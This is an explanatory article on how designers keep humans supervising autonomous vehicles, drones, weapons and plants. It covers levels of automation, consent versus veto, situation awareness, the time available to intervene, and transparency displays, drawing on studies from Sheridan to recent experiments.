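# Human supervision of autonomous machines: showing their state, placing intervention points and keeping a veto over life-critical actions

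## What a human supervisor of an autonomous system does

Human supervision of autonomous machines means keeping a person responsible for a vehicle, robot or weapon that performs its task on its own. The supervisor may sit on board or hundreds of miles away, and may look after one machine or many. Designers must decide which of the machine's actions the supervisor can approve, forbid, correct or stop, and make sure the supervisor knows enough, early enough, to do so. Engineers and psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, at first with remote manipulators, aircraft and industrial plants, and more recently with driverless cars and autonomous weapons.

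A case from Austin, Texas, illustrates most of what a human supervisor does. At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, whose job is to advise the cars from a distance. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), provides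 these details but gives no reason for the wrong answer.

To answer yes or no correctly, the agent had to see the lights and the stop arms, know that they require traffic to wait, and know that a "No" would set the car moving. The agent had to decide while the car stood in the road. Remote agents sometimes do more than answer a yes-or-no question. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB.

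### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a machine runs a task and a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The term is based on an analogy that Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and William Ferrell drew in 1967 between a computer and a manager's staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager.

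Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give a strict and a loose definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing its surroundings, acting, sensing the result and acting again. The loose sense also includes a computer that only translates a person's commands into detailed movements or condenses data for a display. A person at a console may be unable to tell which kind of control is in use, because everything he sees and does passes through the computer. In the strict case, the computer can respond to new information under a blanket authorisation, without anyone approving the particular response.

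The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result in order to plan better. Small adjustments happen continually during monitoring, an intervention leads to new instructions after a while, and learning affects planning only over long periods. The simplest intervention in Sheridan and Hennessy is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the closing doors. One supervisor can also oversee many machines at once, which is much of the commercial appeal.

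The supervisor therefore cannot be aware of everything in the system. Sheridan and Hennessy want the system to supply only the information needed for a particular decision, in the most understandable form, to alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, and to suggest actions or at least show their likely results. The Austin prompt seems to fall short of that standard because, as the NTSB quotes it, it contained a question about the bus but did not say what the car would do with the answer.

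Much of the early engineering was for undersea work. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety in the 1970s, and the obvious substitute was a teleoperator, a machine with sensors and mechanical arms that a person controls from elsewhere. Full automation was not possible because many undersea jobs differ every time, and no robot of the period could work them out alone. Sheridan's laboratory at MIT partly automated the teleoperator by giving it a modest computer. In one of the laboratory's systems, the operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. The operator could stop everything with a button, or take over at once by pulling on the control handle. Because the arm had moved and the handle had not, their positions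 no longer matched when the operator took over, and the system needed a special transition state to realign them.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranks the ways to divide work between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale, which later researchers have both used and criticised. The table paraphrases the levels and adds what each implies if the person does not respond.

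| Level | Division of labour | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | Nothing happens |
| 2 | The computer works out the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore | Nothing happens |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | Nothing happens |
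| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The action goes ahead, unreported |
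| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report | The action goes ahead, perhaps unreported |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report | The computer decides |

### Consent, veto and abort

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to anyone designing a safeguard. At level 5, the system proposes an action and carries it out only if the supervisor consents. At level 6, the system announces an action and carries it out unless the supervisor vetoes it in time. An abort stops an action that has already begun.

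People who write about weapons and robots often use different terms for the same ideas. In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon acts only when a person starts the action, which is consent. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself, but a person can override it. With a human "out of the loop", no person takes part. "On the loop" is ambiguous because it covers both veto and abort, which give very different protection. A veto prevents an action before it does any harm, but an abort has to interrupt an action already in progress, and some actions, such as firing a bullet, cannot be stopped once they start.

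Consent, veto and a bare power to abort differ most clearly in what the machine does when the supervisor does not respond. A supervisor may fail to respond because the radio link has dropped, because twelve other machines need attention, or because he has not understood the question. If the machine needs his consent, it does not act. If he has a veto, the machine goes ahead with the action, and if he can only abort, the action runs to its end.

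Requiring a person's consent is usually the safe choice for firing a weapon, but it can cause problems when a car has to wait in the road for an answer. In December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that late replies in some cases added to congestion on already jammed streets. It blames the gridlock mainly on the outage itself, but it publishes neither the number of requests nor the waiting times, so an outsider cannot judge how much the cars contributed. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more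 decisively, which amounts to asking for consent less often.

Consent guards against silence only. In Austin the person answered, and answered wrongly, and the car did what the answer allowed.

### The terms for driving

Car makers and regulators use the levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and three of its six levels matter for supervision. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a warning. From Level 3 upwards the car has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. A Level 3 ADS can still issue a takeover request, a signal that the person in the driver's seat must resume driving, so that person has to stay available. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the ADS itself brings the car to a minimal risk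 condition, a stable, stopped state, if the trip cannot or should not continue. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4, and the agent in Michigan only supplied information, which the ADS used as it continued driving. The level describes what the ADS must be able to do without a driver and doesn't specify how often it will request advice from someone.

### Situation awareness and Bainbridge's ironies

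Whatever the arrangement, how well the supervisor does the job depends on how well he understands what is going on. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided this understanding, which she called situation awareness, into three levels, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* describes her model as the most widely adopted. At level 1, perception, a pilot reads the altitude and heading. At level 2, comprehension, the pilot combines the readings to understand what is happening. At level 3, projection, the pilot forecasts how things will develop if nobody acts. Each level depends on the ones below it. For the bus in Austin, perception means seeing red lights and stop arms, comprehension means realising that students are boarding and traffic must wait, and projection means foreseeing a child in front of a moving car. A veto depends heavily on projection, since the supervisor has to object to something that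 has not happened yet.

Automation tends to reduce this awareness. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor a machine instead of doing the task. The name is misleading, because a person can have the problem while formally "in" or "on" the loop. The classic account is by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) starts from a designer who considers human operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that may come with little support. Driving has leftover tasks of this sort, such as dealing with closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports a recall over both, after a car attempted to drive past a rolling police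 roadblock.

Bainbridge divides the work automation leaves to the operator into taking over and monitoring. Taking over needs manual skill, which fades without use. After years of watching an automatic process, an experienced operator may control it like a beginner, overcorrecting and making it oscillate, and may then be unable to tell a fault in the plant from their own mistakes. Because operators take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual but have less. They also lack a current picture of the process. Operators in manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who has to act at once can use only minimal information.

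Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if the company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check its decisions in real time. The person monitoring it can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". She argues that where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is technically less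 efficient.

The paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The claims about vigilance rest on many laboratory studies. The suggestion that future operators would lack the skills of the former manual operators then monitoring the plants is presented only as a worry. Experiments on the loss of awareness came later. Not every point applies to every supervisor. A Level 2 driver on an empty motorway faces the full vigilance problem. A remote agent does not have to spot the trouble, because a prompt arrives, and people are good at judging whether a bus has its lights on. But the agent does not get the half hour to develop a feel for the situation, and can look around only for as long as a car can reasonably stand in traffic.

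Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge would have the machine shut itself down, much as a Level 4 car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the plant. For slower failures, thoroughly drilled responses can give operators more time, but they need frequent practice on a realistic simulator. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

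## Deciding which decisions a person must keep

Bainbridge described a designer who automates what he can and leaves the rest to the operator. Nearly forty years later, *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the same habit among some designers.

A designer can avoid this by listing the system's actions and going through them one at a time. For each one, the designer splits the action into stages, rates the action, checks whether a person would have time to intervene, and then chooses between consent, veto, only the power to abort, and no intervention.

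### Listing the actions and splitting them into stages

"Fly the mission" is too coarse an entry for the list of decisions, because a supervisor may want a different level of automation for each part of the mission. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) divides a drone's photography mission into getting airborne, flying to the target through a series of waypoints, taking the picture and ending the mission. A supervisor could insist on approving the launch, give the drone full authority over the flight, let it only recommend how to take the photograph, and have it report on the last step. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* similarly describes a test bed with separate levels for allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control.

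Miller adds that authority can depend on resources. An assistant who may spend $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one who needs approval for anything over $100. Likewise, a delivery robot could cross quiet streets on its own but need approval to cross a main road, so the list may need two entries for crossing a street.

The next step uses a model from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), intended as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. A hospital could let a machine diagnose a patient and leave the treatment to a doctor, or let a doctor's diagnosis trigger an automatic choice of treatment. Miller considers the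 four stages a coarse grouping and would name the actual tasks, such as pointing a sensor and reporting where it points.

Even the coarse version helps explain what happened in Austin, where the remote agent supplied only part of the analysis and the software made the decision. If the designers had wanted a person to decide, they would have had to write the prompt as a question about whether the car may pass the bus.

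### Rating each action

Severity depends on the harm a machine could do both by acting wrongly and by wrongly failing to act. A car that fails to brake may kill a pedestrian, and one that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Reversibility matters separately, because a decision needs less protection if the machine can undo a mistake, such as a drone's bad route.

O'Hara and Higgins give several reasons for keeping people involved. Some tasks have consequences significant enough to require human judgement. Others are too difficult or expensive to automate, or would need sensors that do not exist. People also handle events that the designers did not foresee, and they are the final safeguard when the automation fails. None of these reasons guarantees that a person can do the job. If a sensor is missing, for example, the operator may lack the same information as the machine.

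The designer therefore has to ask whether the person or the machine has better information about each action. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies human supervision of drones, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) that engineers can automate basic skills fairly easily if the sensors are good. She said automation gets harder as tasks depend on rules, then knowledge and finally expertise, especially when uncertainty is high. In one of her examples, a computer-vision system could mistake a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a speed-limit sign. A person would probably still see a stop sign if the camera image was good enough.

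Cummings wants people in the loop wherever uncertainty is likely. In a limited experiment she reported, supervisory control helped under normal conditions but slowed things down as uncertainty grew, though it did no worse than manual control. People may therefore take longest to decide in the situations that most need their judgement.

### The time test

A person can keep a decision only if there is enough time to make it and act on it. The time budget has to exceed the sum of five times:

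**time budget > time to notice + understand + decide + transmit + take effect**

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and its supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice an alert, 3 to understand the situation and 1 to decide. If the command then takes 1 second to reach the car and the car takes 1 second to respond, the total is 8 seconds. These figures are illustrative, and a designer should replace them with measured takeover times.

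A car travelling at 30 metres per second will reach an obstacle first detected 150 metres ahead in 5 seconds. A person needs 8 seconds to respond, so the designer must automate the response. If the car knows about a lane closure 2 kilometres ahead, it has about 67 seconds, so the designer can give that decision to a person.

The usable time is less than 5 seconds because the car also needs room to stop. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 64 metres, so it must start braking within 2.9 seconds of detecting the obstacle. The designer can subtract the braking from the budget or add it to the time to take effect, but should not do both.

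By the same arithmetic, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to detect the obstacle at least 240 metres away for a person to decide what to do about it. If its sensors reached only 150 metres, the car would have to slow to under 19 metres per second, about 67 km/h. Both figures leave out the braking distance. Alternatively, a person could make the decision earlier, for instance by approving the braking rule and the maximum speed before the car sets off.

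The test has to use a slow response time rather than the average, and the more severe the harm, the slower the response it should allow for. If the median response takes 8 seconds, half take longer, and a person given 9 seconds would regularly respond too late.

Supervisors who look after several machines are slower still, because a machine may have to wait for their attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates how many unmanned aircraft one operator can handle. Adding waiting times to the model cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where the operator only handled exceptions. These percentages are predictions for simulated aircraft and won't carry over to a robotaxi fleet. But an operator who has lost track of a vehicle has to work out what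 it is doing before judging what it should do next, and the time test has to include that delay.

### Choosing consent, veto or abort

If an action fails the time test, nobody can usefully consent to or veto it at the time, however severe the harm. The designer must automate it, change the system to allow more time, or leave it out.

For an action that passes, requiring consent is usually best if acting wrongly is worse than waiting, and a veto is usually best if waiting is worse. A power to abort is enough if the supervisor can stop the action partway through before it does much harm. If a mistake would do little harm, or the supervisor has no better information than the machine, an intervention point only takes attention away from other decisions.

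The table applies these rules to a driverless car. The ratings are illustrative, and another designer might dispute some of them.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the car undo it? | Time budget | Who has better information | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for an obstacle 150 m ahead at 30 m/s | Death or grave injury | No | 5 seconds | The car | No intervention |
| Pass a stopped school bus | Death or grave injury | No | As long as the car can safely wait | The person, if the image is clear | Consent |
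| Merge early for a lane closure 2 km ahead | Usually small | Yes, for most of the distance | 67 seconds | Whoever has the newer road information | Veto |
| Pull over after a minor fault | A stop in an awkward place | Yes | Tens of seconds | The car about the fault, the person perhaps about the place | Abort only |
| Choose between two equally safe routes | Delay | Yes | Minutes | The car | No intervention |

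Miller's categories are similar. His "approval" authority is consent. His "override" authority is a veto if the two sides agree on a period when the machine waits for an override, and otherwise it may be only an abort. Miller also warns that a person may fail to intervene in time and that the intervention might destabilise the system, so a designer needs to test for both problems before relying on an override.

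### Consent and veto in experiments

Researchers often call a consent requirement "management by consent". They call the alternative "management by exception", which includes a veto but is broader, because the person may intervene before or after the machine acts. A few experiments compare the two directly or test one closely.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had a single operator supervise varying numbers of simulated remotely operated vehicles in a task that involved finding targets. Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception, which gave the vehicles more autonomy. This suggests that more autonomy doesn't always help a busy operator, though the evidence comes from one simulated task. The advantage of consent may not last as the fleet grows, because each proposal takes some of the operator's attention.

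Two other experiments compared partial with full automation. In a flight simulation reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task this way than under full automation. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* reproduces results from a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris with five conditions: manual work, decision support, "consensual AI", "monitored AI" and full automation. After the automation failed, the people who had worked under full automation performed worst. Both experiments support leaving the person something to decide, but they don't settle whether the person should give consent or hold a veto.

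People who must consent to a machine's actions can still approve flawed ones. In an experiment described in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, the instructions that air traffic control gives to aircraft. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the goals in the clearance were incompatible with each other. In others, the clearance was sound but the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the machine's proposals, but they often failed to detect the conflict and let the flawed action go ahead, especially under time pressure.

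The pilots did particularly badly when the flaw was in how the automation would carry out the clearance, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot may check that the requested change appears in the plan and not look for a second change that nobody requested. Olson and Sarter blame the system's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Since all the pilots worked under management by consent, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with a veto. But a veto also depends on the pilot spotting the flaw, and if the pilot misses it, the automation goes ahead without the pilot having to press a button.

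*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent to management by exception and full automation, chiefly because it gave them control. They moved towards management by exception, where they have only a veto, when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical. A veto makes sense for less critical tasks, but switching to one under time pressure is riskier, because the pilot's silence then counts as permission when he has least time to look. The automation had surprised 78.2% of the respondents at some point, so many of them had already found it hard to predict.

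### The double bind of intervening early or late

Supervisors can choose how long to keep gathering evidence, but the time test treats their decision as a sequence with a fixed length. Dekker and Woods (1999) studied this choice in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Planners at the time proposed "free flight", in which aircraft would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other. Controllers would become managers who stepped in only for exceptions.

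Free flight did not exist yet, so Dekker and Woods staged incidents that might happen under it. They gathered four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and an airline pilot in front of a mock radar display and gave them rules that included faked pages from future handbooks. In one incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft lost its radio and possibly its altitude reporting and collision-avoidance equipment. The crew had just reported starting to climb, so nobody knew the aircraft's altitude. The group also disagreed about whether it would land at the nearest suitable airport or continue to its home base.

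One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. The others objected that this would cause a mad scramble and might use twice the space necessary. The group also considered having every aircraft announce its manoeuvres in advance, but a busy controller could not have listened to them all. Another option was to control only the aircraft at the front, which would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace. A general warning would have been little use because nobody could say what the silent aircraft was going to do. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming pilots would have a better view.

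Dekker and Woods conclude that the controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much authority to take from each. They call the choice of timing a double bind. Early intervention is hard to justify because it is not yet clear which aircraft are in danger, so the restrictions have to be broad. Broad restrictions reduce traffic, overload the controller and annoy pilots who see no reason for them. Late intervention can be limited to a few aircraft, but it is hard to carry out because the controller has to take more authority from each one, giving detailed instructions while the situation is getting worse.

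Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm does not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the threshold. If it is high, the controller takes over in the middle of a crisis, and if it is low, the alarm often sounds before there is anything meaningful to act on. They also distinguish an anomaly, which is a disturbance in the traffic, from an exception, which is a judgement that the people or machines in charge are not handling the disturbance well. Software can measure the distance between two aircraft far more easily than it can judge whether their pilots have the situation under control.

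Experience may not solve this problem either. After a near miss, controllers may start to intervene earlier. But when they intervene early, they can't see whether they needed to, so they may gradually return to waiting longer, until another near miss occurs. Supervisors of newly automated steel plants had a related problem, according to a 1976 report that Dekker and Woods cite. They could not tell whether the automatic system was already correcting a fault or how their own action would interfere with it, and they frequently let faults escalate.

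The study was small and exploratory, and it measured neither response times nor error rates. Six people arguing around one display may also reach fewer decisions than a single controller would. But the participants had no hard time limit and still could not agree, so time pressure was not the only difficulty. A designer who gives someone a veto should settle in advance what counts as grounds for using it, and should not penalise a supervisor who uses it early and turns out to be wrong. Broad but mild interventions also help. In another of the incidents, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft where not to go than to direct each one.

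### What more automation does to performance

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis of how increasing automation affects people. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages or covered later stages, for example by handling decisions as well as analysis. The experiments measured very different things, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by outcome, giving tied ranks to outcomes that did not differ significantly. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1, for each experiment and averaged the results.

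More automation went with better performance as long as everything worked (average tau +0.51). When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34). Situation awareness (−0.29) and subjective workload (−0.24) also declined with more automation. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. In one of the clearest cases, Li, Wickens and colleagues used a simulated robotic arm and found that more automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with poorer situation awareness.

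In six experiments, the more automated systems chose the action as well as analysing the situation. Across these experiments, a higher degree of automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (−0.90). The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over.

The −0.90 figure calls for caution because only two of the six experiments seem, from their individual results, to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both tested students. The method also produces extreme values easily, since an experiment with two conditions can only score −1, 0 or +1. The general trade-off has wider support, and Johnson (2025) still presents it as clear.

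### The dispute over levels of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that designers of complex systems should not rely on the meta-analysis or on levels of automation generally. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that one of those four used military personnel working outside their own specialty. With more automation, routine performance improved in one of the four, got worse in another and did not change significantly in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation did not change routine performance or workload, but it improved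 situation awareness, which had been predicted to get worse.

They also describe practitioners who tried levels of automation and gave them up. A working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had started with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots, then discovered that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations that do not fit on a single scale. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the concept of levels useful, and nobody said yes.

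Cummings complained to the National Academies workshop that her engineering students take the level numbers literally and, given a "level five", set out to design to it. She thinks a single mission involves several levels, which vary by task and even by phase of flight.

David Kaber, an engineer who helped to develop one of the scales, defends levels of automation. His paper opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, according to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber accepts that the experiments give inconsistent results but argues that levels are useful, and that researchers should be reluctant to discard the best thing they can offer designers until they have a replacement. He wants more detailed levels based on how people actually respond. *Some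 recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) gives the example of a more detailed version of the SAE levels for cars. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) takes a similar position and argues that researchers can adjust the trade-off model to meet some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly is not useful, and that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep it. They doubt more detail would help, because they think the concept itself is faulty.

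The critics have the stronger argument about what levels predict for expert operators, but their evidence is thin too. A zero in their comparison means only that an experiment found no significant difference, and small experiments often miss real differences. Only one of the four experiments with non-students tested what happened after the automation failed, when the lumberjack effect should matter most. The critics' objection also concerns what levels predict about people. Engineers can specify, for each action, whether a machine acts or waits when its supervisor is silent, without predicting anything about the supervisor.

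## Showing the supervisor what the system is doing and will do next

The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study approved flawed actions partly because the displays showed them little of what the automation would do next. Consent and veto both work only if the supervisor can see an action coming and judge whether it is right, and that ability depends largely on the display.

### What the display has to carry

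A supervisor needs six kinds of information about the machine. The table gives an example of each for a drone that inspects power lines.

| Information | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mode and goal | What the machine is doing now, and for what purpose | "Flying itself to pylon 14" |
| Perception | What it has detected, and where it cannot see | Cables outlined, the area behind the trees shaded |
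| Planned action and timing | The next action and when it starts | "Descends to 20 m in 15 seconds" |
| Confidence | How far the estimate behind the plan could be out | "Battery lasts 6 to 9 more minutes" |
| Limits | What the machine cannot do or does not know | "No wind reading below 30 m" |
| Conditions for changing course | What would make it do something else | "Returns home if wind exceeds 12 m/s" |

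The last row can prevent needless interventions. A drone operator who knows that the drone will turn back at 12 metres per second can leave it alone at 10.

Researchers who design robots as members of human teams set three related requirements. Observability means the robot makes its status, knowledge and intentions visible to others. Predictability means people can rely on its behaviour when they plan their own. Directability means people can steer what it does. A display can make a robot observable without making it directable. If the drone's screen shows calm air but the operator knows a gale is blowing, the operator needs a way to correct the wind figure, because cancelling the flight would leave the error in place for the next one.

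Future users' preferences are a poor guide to designing the screen. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned vehicles about their tasks and the automation they expected. They avoided asking which displays the experts preferred, because their earlier research had found that experts' intuitions about displays are unreliable. The interviews showed that existing screens did not meet even operators' needs at the time. Cook and Smallman expect supervisors to watch the goals and progress of several missions, whereas operators now watch one vehicle and its sensors, so a copy of the pilot's instrument panel would give supervisors the wrong information.

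### The transparency model

The best-known scheme for deciding what to display comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the problem of understanding an autonomous system. They call an interface transparent if it helps the operator understand the system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

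Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. In one prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, a dashed line on a map marks a possible route and becomes solid once the operator confirms it.

Level 2 covers the reasons, including the constraints the system considered. Suppose the software recommends sending a vehicle that is not the closest to the target. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display in which a larger icon means an earlier arrival and a more solid icon means better equipment for the task. The operator can see at a glance that the closest vehicle would arrive first but is poorly equipped for the task, because its icon is large but faint. Another display shows the fuel supply as a grid of blocks, with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would use too much fuel, its blocks fall below the line.

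Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen, including the likely result, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. It also covers the system's limitations, such as a record of unreliable performance in certain conditions.

Unlike Endsley's levels, these three are separate kinds of information, and a display may not need them all. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its expected result. This is plausible for a veto with a short time limit, but according to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, nobody had tested it.

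Chen and colleagues consider transparency successful when the operator accepts sound proposals and overrides bad ones. They do not expect it to raise trust, because a good display should make people trust an unreliable system less. The familiar failures are accepting a bad proposal (misuse) and overriding a sound one (disuse). Chen and colleagues add a third, in which the operator rightly rejects a proposal but replaces it with another mistake. A display that exposes a bad plan should therefore also help the operator find a better one.

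Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. An increase in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds rise from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. Chen and colleagues found the literature unclear about the best format and offered only general advice, which was to use ranges and graphics rather than bare probabilities and to train people to read them. They also advise military designers to present the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, since people take more risks when thinking about losses. That advice is a poor fit for a veto, because a supervisor who has to object needs to know how the plan might fail. It seems safer to show the chance of success together with the most likely way the plan could fail.

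More elaborate graphics also have problems. One research group combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues object that users would have to memorise too many combinations, and that icons with different meanings could look almost identical.

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades systems from 0 to 5 separately for users, accident investigators and other groups. For users, level 1 requires information such as a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3 the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to the user. A supervisor with a veto benefits more from level 4 than from level 3, because explaining an action after it has happened is too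 late to prevent it. But a supervisor with five seconds to object has no time to ask, so the important answers need to be on the screen already.

### Whether more information leads to better decisions

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one block for each level of transparency. The basic screen showed only the plans. The next level added the reasons for the recommendation, and the highest added notes on what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In three of the eight missions in each block, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence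 report.

The table gives the results as Bhaskara reports them. The figures for the basic screen follow from the increases she gives.

| Screen | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons alone produced nearly all the improvement in accepting good plans, while the notes on uncertainty helped participants catch bad ones. Participants took no longer to decide with the fuller screens and reported no extra workload. However, each block had only three wrong plans, so the rise from 55% to 81% means the average participant caught about 2.4 of them instead of 1.7.

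Later results give less reason to think that showing more of a system's reasoning helps people reject bad advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each made 200 similar choices between two vehicles, with up to 25 seconds per choice and advice from software that was right 75% of the time. A basic display showed how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A fuller display added bar graphs of how it had calculated each score and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. With the fuller display, students accepted good advice more often, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. They did not reject bad advice any more often, and their general tendency to agree with the software increased.

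The way the software went wrong may explain the difference. In Mercado's experiment, the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, and the mistake lay outside it. In the 2024 experiment, the explanation contained the mistake. The software had left out the rain or miscalculated its effect, so the graph was missing a symbol or showed a wrong number. Students had to compare the graph with the map to catch this, and the graph's neatness may have led some of them not to check. Neither experiment tested this idea directly, but it suggests that a screen should show the raw evidence beside the machine's interpretation, for example the camera image with the detected objects outlined on top.

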